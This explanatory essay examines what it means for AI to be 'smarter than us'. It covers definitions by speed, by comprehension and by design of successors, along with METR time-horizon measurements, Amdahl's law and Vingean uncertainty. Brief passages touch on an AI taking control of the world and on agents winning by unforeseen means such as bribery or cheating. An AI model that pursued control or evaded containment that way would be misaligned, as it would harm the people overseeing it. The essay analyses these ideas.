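# What "smarter than us" means for AI: definitions by speed, by comprehension and by the ability to design more capable successors

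## What a claim that an AI is smarter than humans has to specify

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people would otherwise need their minds, and people have compared it with human intelligence since the field began. Computers overtook people at arithmetic long ago and at chess later. Company heads, researchers and journalists now make a much broader claim, that AI systems are, or soon will be, smarter than humans. Two terms are common in discussions of this claim: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at about the human level across most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which means AI far beyond human ability in general.

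People disagree about what makes an AI smarter than humans. Some mean that it does human thinking much faster, some that people can't follow its thinking, and some that it is better than people at designing more capable successors. Most often, they mean that it outperforms people at nearly everything, regardless of how it does so.

### Tasks, humans, margin and conditions

On any of these readings, a claim that an AI is "smarter than us" has to specify four things: the tasks, the humans it is compared with, the margin, and the time, tools and money available to each side. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) identifies three questions left open by the stock phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The margin also has to be specified, because "better" covers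 both a system that beats an expert 51 times in 100 and one that never loses.

A claim that an AI is smarter than humans has to specify which humans, known as the *reference class*. The median adult, the well-educated adult, the specialist and the whole human population set very different thresholds, and someone who writes only "humans" can pick whichever suits the claim after seeing the results. The claim also has to specify the tasks, since they can be picked afterwards in the same way.

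Test conditions are the easiest detail to forget to specify. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) guessed that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. If he was right, human scores on those tests depended on whether people were allowed to use a workstation. An AI's score can similarly depend on how much its developer spends, since running a system for longer, or running more copies of it, often produces a better answer.

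### One system, three comparisons

In a hypothetical example, an AI system that does theoretical physics correctly solves 95 of 100 graduate exam problems, taking about a minute on each. Given an open research problem and a week, it finds a correct new result one time in ten.

An AI that does well on a physics exam beats the median adult so easily that the comparison is nearly useless. Most adults couldn't begin the exam, even after a weekend with a textbook. A good physics student also beats the median adult by almost as much, and people don't find that alarming.

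Only the open problems distinguish the system from the best specialist, because both get nearly everything on the examination right. Suppose that, given the same week, she solves three in ten of the problems in her own subfield and none outside it. The system is then worse than her in that subfield and better nearly everywhere else in physics, so anyone who reports a single verdict has chosen which tasks to count without saying so.

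A research field of ten thousand people, each working 2,000 hours a year, puts in 20 million hours. One copy of the system, taking a fresh problem every week, produces about five correct results a year, far fewer than the field. Ten thousand copies produce about 52,000, which is probably more than the field produces if one simply counts results. However, the copies may well duplicate one another's findings more often than people with different training do, and somebody has to sort the 52,000 correct results from 468,000 incorrect ones.

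The system is the same throughout. The verdict moves with the reference class and, in the last case, with the budget for extra copies.

### Operational tests and good definitions

Specifying all four things turns the claim into an *operational test*, a stated procedure with tasks, a comparison group, resources and a pass mark, whose result two observers would agree on. For the physics system, a panel independent of the developer might write twenty research problems and keep them secret until the start. The system and ten leading specialists would each get twenty weeks and the same budget, and graders would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The system would pass if it solved at least twice as many problems as the best of the ten. People could still argue about whether this is a good test of being smarter, but they would have little room to argue about whether the system had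 passed. Aguilera Briones treats the possibility of failure as essential, because no result can count as passing unless some result would count as failing.

The test also has to measure the right thing. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) adopts four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for further inquiry, and simple. Chen's example of a bad definition is intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact but has nothing to do with what people mean by intelligence.

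A good definition of "smarter than us" has to be one that people can test before the consequences arrive, with a pass mark set before anyone sees the results. People might be able to check the definition "an AI is smarter than us if it can take control of the world from us" only when it was too late for the answer to matter.

A definition of "smarter than humans" should also exclude things that obviously aren't minds. A loose enough definition by speed would include a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic faster than any accountant. An equally loose definition by incomprehensibility would include a hurricane, because nobody can follow its every eddy, and one by skill at producing intelligence would include natural selection, because it produced the human brain.

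The definition should also track what people worry about, which is mostly their jobs, weapons and whether humans stay in charge. This can make it harder to measure, because an ability such as outmanoeuvring a government is very hard to test safely, while exam marks are easy to collect but have little to do with these worries. Carnap accepted that a concept might have to depart from everyday usage to be more useful. His example was the zoologists' concept of fish, which excludes the whales that everyday speech once included. Any workable definition of "smarter than us" will probably have to depart from everyday usage too.

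### AGI claims without an agreed test

Arguments over AGI show why a claim about AI intelligence has to specify a test. Aguilera Briones reconstructs a claim, circulated between 2023 and 2025, that generative AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones then checks this claim against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

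If AGI means beating people at tasks, the claim can hold if everyone accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. If it means doing most economically valuable work, the claim can't be judged without evidence that the systems could replace workers on a broad scale. On Google DeepMind's scale, the systems were at the first level. A psychometric definition, which adapts the tests psychologists use on people, requires an AI to match a well-educated adult across ten domains of ability. The systems fell short of this, most clearly in storing long-term memories. They also fell short of the AI researcher François Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system picks up skills it has not prepared for. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy.

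Comparing AI with the same well-educated adult gives the verdict "AGI is here" under one definition and "not yet" under another. Later systems have surpassed the scores, so the individual verdicts would need redoing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the scoring criteria and did the scoring, and concedes that independent raters have not yet tried the method.

The main argument, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that nobody can publicly judge a claim that smarter-than-human AI has arrived until someone has fixed the operative definition, the reference class, the tasks and the rule for certifying the result. More evidence about capabilities won't settle these choices. This seems right, but the choice of definition matters only after a system has met one definition on the list and before a system has met them all, when the claim would hold whichever definition people preferred.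 That period could be long, because the systems in question were far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

A defender of the claim can reply that the stricter definitions set unreasonable requirements. On this view, a machine that does most of what employers pay an educated adult to do shouldn't also need the adult's long-term memory. Aguilera Briones grants that the reply has force, but it is an argument about which definition to use, and its proponents should say so. The answer may also depend on the definition's purpose. Some false alarms are acceptable in a definition meant to trigger precautions early but would not be in one used to settle a legal or commercial dispute.

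The certification rule had financial consequences in the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, which Aguilera Briones traces through public reports and company announcements. Both companies had every incentive to be clear about the AGI threshold, yet they changed its role twice within seven years. Under the terms in force from 2019, it was apparently up to OpenAI to make the initial determination that AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026 they amended the deal again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and the remaining payments independent of technological milestones. The reasons aren't in the public documents.

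### Vinge's two kinds of superhumanity and Bostrom's three forms

Even a complete comparison doesn't specify in what respect the machine is better. Vinge made an early distinction between "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than greater speed. He found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

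In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but faster by several orders of magnitude. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter, with an advantage over humans at least as large as the one humans have over chimpanzees or elephants. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.

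The collective form is the odd one out, and it bears directly on who "us" is.

### Whether an organisation already counts

Groups of people routinely do intellectual work that no member could do alone. The examples in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* include a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than any one person in it, and a trivia team, which may answer more questions than its best player. Bostrom counts firms, academic communities and humankind as collective intelligences. In his account, a group gets smarter when it gains members, its members improve, or it organises them better. It does best at work that can be divided into parts that people do in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle.

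*Are corporations superintelligent*, from the introductory AI risk website AISafety.info, calls large companies superintelligent only in a limited sense. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move. Ten thousand average physicists probably couldn't have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. This last claim is a conjecture that nobody has tested, though it is plausible that some problems can't be divided into ten thousand pieces.

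Bostrom's own definition excludes today's organisations because it measures collectives against early twenty-first-century performance, including that of organisations. He concedes that this standard is relative. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and people have acquired writing and printing, so present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. To show what would qualify now, he imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in every 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth's 7 quadrillion people would include 700,000 of them at once.

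More geniuses might not produce more discoveries. One commenter under *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's post on Bostrom's chapter, pointed out that Europe had under 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton. The commenter claimed, from an analysis that the thread doesn't reproduce, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the inability of a large scientific community to absorb its own output. Others replied that earlier scientists had simply taken the easy discoveries. A graphene researcher said each of his experiments had to be far more complicated than the one before. Someone also asked whether anyone would expect today's rate of progress to survive a cut in the number of scientists to the level of the 1700s. This evidence is anecdotal apart from one unpublished count, so it doesn't show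 how output grows with the number of researchers, but it gives reason not to assume that ten thousand researchers would produce ten thousand times as much as one.

In his next chapter, Bostrom defines two baselines that specify the reference class more usefully than the label "collective superintelligence" does. The "human baseline" is a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. The "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Bostrom fixes both at their levels in about 2014 so that they don't change as people become more capable. A large company is well above the human baseline on work it can divide up, but well below the civilization baseline. Those two comparisons answer most of the question of whether the company is "really" superintelligent.

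A claim that an AI is smarter than humans should count minds the same way on both sides. A single copy of the system can be compared with a single person, but the pooled work of ten thousand copies should be compared with the work of a large organised group. If that many copies together beat one expert, the result proves much less than it appears to.

*Superintelligence 5* compares minds to bakers, who can get better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Adding minds looks more like a means to speed or quality than a separate way of being smarter, and it is often a poor means to speed. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one.

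### The four definitions

Four definitions remain. The first comes from Vinge's weak superhumanity, and the second is related to Bostrom's quality superintelligence. The third comes from the "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, and the fourth is closest to what Bostrom and most others generally mean by "superintelligence". No one can test any of these definitions without first specifying the tasks, reference class, margin and conditions.

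- Speed definition: a system is smarter than us if it does what human minds do, at the same quality, in much less time.
- Comprehension definition: a system is smarter than us if it succeeds by thinking that humans cannot easily follow.
- Successor definition: a system is smarter than us if it is better than humans at designing more capable AI systems.
- Breadth definition: a system is smarter than us if it outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task, however it does so.

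## Definition by speed: the same thinking in less time

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, software that reproduces everything one person's brain does, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times normal speed, the emulated person gets through a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. Bostrom also considers a speed-up of a million, at which a year of thinking takes about 31.5 seconds and a thousand years takes just under nine hours.

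The outside world would seem almost frozen to such a mind. At a million times normal speed, a one-minute wait would feel like nearly two years. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggests that the mind might cope partly by being very tiny or living in a virtual world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superintelligence. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, sets out the arithmetic. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million. If it took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

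The figure of a thousand is an assumption. As the supplement acknowledges, it covers the information that a spike carries but not the computation that decides whether a neuron fires, and scientists don't agree on how many transistors that computation would take. The argument estimates how fast physics would allow human-style thinking to run once somebody knew which computation to run, not how fast any existing AI thinks. Still, the estimate makes it hard to believe that human speed is anywhere near the physical limit.

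The definition is appealing partly because it requires no new kind of thought. Someone who doubts that any mind could surpass ours as ours surpasses a chimpanzee's can still accept that a mind like ours could run faster. Speed is also easier to quantify. *Superintelligence 5* points out that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of someone's intelligence by a particular factor, whereas "ten times faster" has a plain meaning.

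The definition still has to specify whose thinking is sped up. Bostrom's version covers everything a human intellect can do. *Speed superintelligence*, a short entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a typical human mind. A typical adult running a million times faster would meet Pablo's definition, but would meet Bostrom's only if enough extra time could make up for lesser ability, which Vinge's example of a fast dog gives reason to doubt.

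### The speed factor

The obvious measure is a *speed factor*, the time a human takes to do a piece of work divided by the time the AI takes to do it equally well. If an engineer needs ten hours for a job, the AI needs one hour, and graders can't tell the results apart, the speed factor is 10.

Time spent on failed attempts has to count. The hypothetical physics system from earlier takes about a minute on an exam problem. If a good student takes half an hour, the system's speed factor on exams is nearly 30. On open research problems, the system succeeds one week in ten, so it averages ten weeks per correct result. The specialist succeeds three weeks in ten in her own subfield and averages a little over three weeks per result, so the system's speed factor there is about a third.

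The human time is hard to measure. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt many of the tasks it sets the AI. A note by one of the researchers behind this work (METR, 2026) estimates that using the ordinary average of their times, instead of METR's geometric mean, would raise the human figures by about 25%. The note adds that top engineers would be faster than METR's recruits. The recruits also lack the background that someone in the job would have. A speed factor calculated from their times would therefore overstate the AI's relative speed.

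According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, current AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor) are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete successfully. They take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go where a person would write it in stages, and they need to look up less. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the agent's set-up and the company supplying the computing.

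A speedup of "several times" is far below 10,000, and it leaves out the tasks on which the agents fail. The advantage also seems to shrink as the work gets harder. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often solved simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as tasks got harder and budgets grew. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an entry in a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. For every model, human labour was better value once the budget passed a threshold of at most $3,300. These results compare costs rather than hours, and newer models may do better, but they are a reason not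 to assume that a speed factor measured on short tasks applies to long ones.

A fair test of the speed definition would therefore need long tasks as well as short ones. An independent panel could choose 100 tasks from many kinds of work, each taking an expert between an hour and a month. A pocket calculator would fail nearly all of them. Graders would mark blind, as in the physics test, and the time recorded for each task would include every attempt until a result met the expert's standard. The system might pass if its speed factor reached 1,000 on at least 90 of the tasks, which is roughly what Bostrom's "several orders of magnitude" would require.

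### Serial speed, throughput and elapsed time

One fast mind and many slow ones can finish a project in the same time. *Serial speed* is how fast one line of thought runs. *Throughput* is how much work many copies finish in parallel. *Elapsed time* is the time from a project's start to its end, including waiting. Bostrom's example of an emulation concerns serial speed, while many reports of very fast AI work concern throughput or elapsed time.

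*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives enough detail about one project to separate them. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In May 2026 he used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He set up about 50 automated workflows and ran at most four at once, each with 16 copies of Claude, so up to about 64 copies worked at the same time. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

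Taking 11 days instead of a year is a speedup of about 33 times in elapsed time. The copies' combined throughput peaked at about 1,300 lines a minute, or roughly 20 lines a minute per copy, a pace no engineer can keep up.

The comparison looks quite different over the whole job. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would have put in 6,000 hours, while 64 copies running day and night for 11 days put in nearly 17,000. On those figures, a copy did only about a third as much per hour as an engineer. Some copies were probably idle part of the time, but even if half were idle on average, a copy would still have done less per active hour than an engineer. The project finished quickly because many copies ran around the clock.

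Most of the 11 days went on things other than writing the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the first full draft at about two days, and at that point nothing worked. Sumner's copies then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, and after those the failures in Bun's test suite. Some tests took more than a minute. One slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Some copies also undid others' unsaved changes until Sumner banned the commands responsible.

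Bun is a good case for the "equal quality" part of the test, because its test suite makes over a million checks and didn't depend on the language the program was written in. The new version passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged it. It introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and it fixed 128 bugs from the old version. The figure for a human team is weak, because no team did the translation by hand and the figure is an estimate by Sumner, who works for Anthropic. Translation also suits many copies working in parallel unusually well, since 1,448 files can go to different copies at once and the old program shows what each new file should do.

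### METR's time horizon is not a speed

The *time horizon*, METR's best-known measurement of AI, is the length of task at which an AI system has a given chance of success, usually 50%. Task length is given in minutes or hours of human working time, so people easily mistake the time horizon for a speed. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, runs the AI on each task several times, and fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

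A system with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours. The human time measures the task's difficulty, so the horizon is the same whether the system finishes in 20 minutes or three days. Throughput doesn't affect the horizon either, because METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. By February 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The system had solved some of the hardest tasks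 in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its limit lay. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR's further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful.

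The time horizon is uneven even as a scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

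The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap is growing. He uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not released comparable detail. This dispute matters a lot for forecasts of what AI can do unaided, but little for the speed definition, because a system could have a very long horizon and still work at a human pace.

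### Amdahl's law and the parts that do not speed up

The main objection to the speed definition is that thinking is only part of most projects. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human still has to wait for cells to divide, factories to be built and committees to hold their scheduled meetings.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in the 1960s, and the formula that now carries his name shows how much waiting matters. Let *p* be the share of a project's original time that speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it does so. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, so

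overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose that thinking takes up 80% of a project and is sped up 1,000 times. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.0008, or 0.2008, of its original time, which makes it about 5 times faster. If it used to take five years, the four years of thinking now take about a day and a half, and the year of waiting still takes a year. Speeding up the thinking a million times instead would save at most another day and a half. The table gives the overall speed-up for other shares.

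| Share of the project that speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

Once an AI thinks much faster than people, the share of a project's time spent thinking matters more for most projects than the exact speed factor. That share is close to 100% in pure mathematics and high in much of software, but small in a clinical trial that follows patients for five years. Serial speed a million times ours would transform the first two fields but do little to shorten the trial.

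The best evidence on a whole research programme comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

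A doubling is much less than one might expect from the rate at which copies of Claude wrote code for Bun. Under Amdahl's law, the overall speed would double if half of the work became almost instantaneous and the other half didn't change, but also if all of it became twice as fast. The difference matters because in the first case making the AI even faster would achieve almost nothing. To tell which happened, someone would have to record how long each part of the work takes. METR's note on time horizons makes a similar point about individual tasks, where working out a speed-up means measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

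### Can a fast mind avoid the waiting?

In Amdahl's law, the slow part stays the same size, but a fast mind might be able to shrink it by replacing some experiments with simulations. This works where people already know the underlying laws well enough, as engineers do for many aircraft parts, but works badly where the experiment is meant to discover those laws. Simulations also take computer time. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, an hour-long simulation would feel like a 114-year wait.

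A more promising reply is that a fast mind could choose its experiments better. Someone with the equivalent of a century to think between experiments could learn much more from each result and skip many experiments that a hurried researcher would run. If that halved the waiting in the example above, the ceiling on the overall speed-up would rise from 5 to 10. There is probably a lot of room for better choices, since two leading contributors to the language-model contest told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. However, choosing well takes judgement, and the unhelpful tests that AI models designed for METR suggest that current systems have less of it than good researchers do, which more thinking time may not fix.

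Copies also help. A thousand copies can plan and supervise a thousand experiments at once, but they need a thousand sets of equipment, and they can't shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. They would do little to speed up clinical trials or committee meetings.

A fast mind still has to wait for physical experiments, but so do people, so it can still have an advantage over them. In computer security or financial trading, where reaction speed can matter, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than its human opponents could act many times before they understood its first move.

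## Definition by comprehension: thinking that humans cannot easily follow

Under the comprehension definition, a mind is smarter than us if it succeeds through reasoning that people can't easily follow, even if they read its notes, which wouldn't help them much. People would also lose track of a mind that ran a thousand times faster than theirs, but they could catch up later by reading its notes.

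### The gap between humans and other animals

Bostrom's quality superintelligence is the best illustration of such a mind, since its lead over us would be at least as large as ours over chimpanzees. He argues that neither speed nor numbers fully explains our own lead. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and people have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. Yet none of these animals has complex language, which even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference comes from particular features of the human brain.

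Bostrom's other argument concerns differences between people. Someone with congenital amusia can't recognise a simple tune but is normal in most other respects, so ordinary abilities seem to need specialised circuitry as well as general processing power. There may therefore be useful talents that no human has. A machine with special circuitry for engineering might see what is wrong with a design as effortlessly as we see that a photograph shows a chair. It might also have a much larger working memory. People can keep only four or five items in mind at once, and he suggests that a machine that can hold more could grasp intuitively what we have to work out step by step.

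He expects the advantage to matter most on problems with many interdependent parts, where nobody can check a partial solution on its own. *Superintelligence 5* describes the idea more simply as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, whether or not the system is better at the tasks humans can do.

The comparison with animals is only suggestive. Chimpanzees can't follow a lecture on anything, but people can learn a great deal from explanations, so a mind far beyond ours might not leave us as lost as we leave chimpanzees. Whether enough explanation and time would always be sufficient is disputed. A hunter-gatherer band is also an imperfect test of what individual brains can do, because it inherits techniques from many generations. Finally, Bostrom defines quality by what a mind can achieve, so our struggling to follow it is a likely consequence rather than part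 of the definition.

### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him nobody could write that story. An author can't easily give a character better plans than the author can think of.

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital, an online encyclopedia, uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict all its moves, but you can still predict that it will probably beat you. Yudkowsky calls this state *Vingean uncertainty*, in which we are less confident about a clever agent's exact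 actions and more confident about their outcome.

Chess players can put a number on that confidence. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to 0.76, 400 points to 0.91, and 800 points to about 0.99. After each game, both ratings change more if the result was more surprising. If one game can change a rating by at most 20 points, a player who loses to someone rated 800 points higher drops only about 0.2 points, but she gains nearly 20 if she wins.

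Suppose a strong club player rated 2000 plays 100 games against a world champion rated 2800. She should expect to score about one point, perhaps from two draws. The champion's moves are much harder to predict than the result. Some are easy to guess, such as recapturing a piece, so suppose she has an 80% chance of guessing each one. Her chance of guessing all 40 of the champion's moves in a game is then about 1 in 7,500, and the ones she misses are probably the ones that beat her.

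Her confidence about the result comes from the record of earlier games, which she can use without understanding any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a similar view of computer models, *computational reliabilism*, on which scientists may trust a process that usually gives trustworthy results even if they can't see how it works. Critics reply that complex simulations are often too new to have earned that trust. The same would be true of an AI advising on a decision nobody had faced before. There might be no clear winner or long record of results, as there is in chess, and people might be unable to predict either the advice or its outcome.

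Random moves are hard to predict too, so unpredictability by itself can't be a sign of intelligence. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your predictions of the next move are the same for both programs, but you should expect to do much better against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength you missed.

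Researchers could use this difference to tell clever moves from noise without understanding the moves themselves. They would record people's predictions, pick out the moves that most surprised those people, and check whether those moves tended to help or hurt the machine.

The argument about Deep Blue shows that a much weaker player can't predict all of a stronger player's moves, but a player you can't predict isn't necessarily stronger than you. Equally good players regularly surprise each other, because a position often has several good moves.

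### Uncontainable agents and efficient ones

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if the people facing it can't think of everything it might try there and have only a vague idea of its abilities and limits. This is a broader difficulty than failing to guess its next move. To a novice, a powerful chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and upset the board.

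Being smarter is the classic way to be uncontainable, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also allows for an uncontainable agent that is less competent than a human. Such an agent might search among possibilities that people handle badly, and surprise them without outperforming them. Conversely, even a brilliant agent is containable at noughts and crosses, where people can learn to play perfectly and force a draw.

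Few real situations are that simple. Even chess becomes more complicated if the players can do more than move their pieces. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, lists other ways to win, including bribing the opponent and switching pieces when he isn't looking.

In the strong form of uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might think of running river water through it. If a visitor showed him the plans for an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect it to work, because he wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

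An entry on LessWrong, another online forum, gives arguments on both sides of whether an AI could surprise us in the same way. Earlier generations couldn't anticipate modern technology even though they had the same kind of brain as we do, and it would be odd if we were the first to know all the laws of nature that matter. Human psychology also seems complicated enough to contain many surprises. But we understand some subjects much better. For example, we know enough chemistry to be confident that no mind, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

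The air conditioner example does not fit a definition of intelligence well, because the two centuries differ mostly in knowledge. An average engineer today could baffle the cleverest person of the eleventh century with the machine, but that person might have understood it after a few lessons. Similarly, an AI that only knew more facts than we do could be strongly uncontainable without being a better thinker.

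Yudkowsky's concept of *efficiency* is about mistakes. An agent is efficient relative to you, according to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, if it never makes a real error in the domain that you could systematically predict in advance. There are two kinds:

- *Epistemic efficiency* means that you can't predict which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you can't tell beforehand that it will guess 10% too high.
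- *Instrumental efficiency* means that the agent's strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

The closest familiar example of epistemic efficiency is the short-term share prices of large companies. These prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which will change by 10% within a month. A chess program playing an ordinary person is an example of instrumental efficiency. If the program's move looks like a mistake to her, she should assume she has missed something. A grandmaster with hours to study the position might reasonably disagree with the program, at least with those available when Yudkowsky wrote the entry.

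An agent can have either efficiency or uncontainability without the other. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is efficient relative to everyone, but nobody has trouble following its play. The incompetent agent that searches in strange places is uncontainable but not efficient, because it makes many mistakes that people could predict.

In the comments on Arbital, one reader objected that being smarter in every way is too demanding a threshold, because a system can be dangerous or economically valuable long before it reaches it. The reply was that people do often assume efficiency when their argument needs much less, but that we should still expect it from a powerful enough mind and can use it to distinguish such a mind from a corporation. The objection seems right about efficiency across all domains. Efficiency within one domain is more useful here, because an agent can't achieve it just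 by being hard to predict.

### Five meanings of "cannot follow"

People who say that humans can't follow a system's thinking may have any of five failures in mind. Each needs its own test.

| What people cannot do | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next step | They write down their prediction before the system acts | A club player facing a world champion |
| Produce the result unaided | They try the same problem without the system's help | Most people reading a great novel |
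| Check the result | They sort the system's answers from a set of plausible wrong ones | A reader of a fifty-year forecast |
| Understand it after an explanation | They study the best explanation, then answer questions about altered versions of the problem | A chimpanzee and an air conditioner |
| Do any of these in the time available | They take one of the other tests with a deadline | A person watching automated share trading |

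People very often fail to predict each other's steps. A novice rated 1200 has the same expected score against the club player as the club player has against the champion, and is probably just as bad at guessing all of the club player's moves as she is at guessing the champion's. But nobody would say that the club player's mind is beyond human comprehension, because she can explain her moves after the game and the novice can learn from them.

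People can often check what they couldn't have produced. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may be impractical even with a computer, but once they are found, anyone can check them by multiplication. An eleventh-century householder couldn't have invented an air conditioner, but he could have told whether one worked by sitting in the room. A fifty-year forecast is much harder to check before the fifty years have passed.

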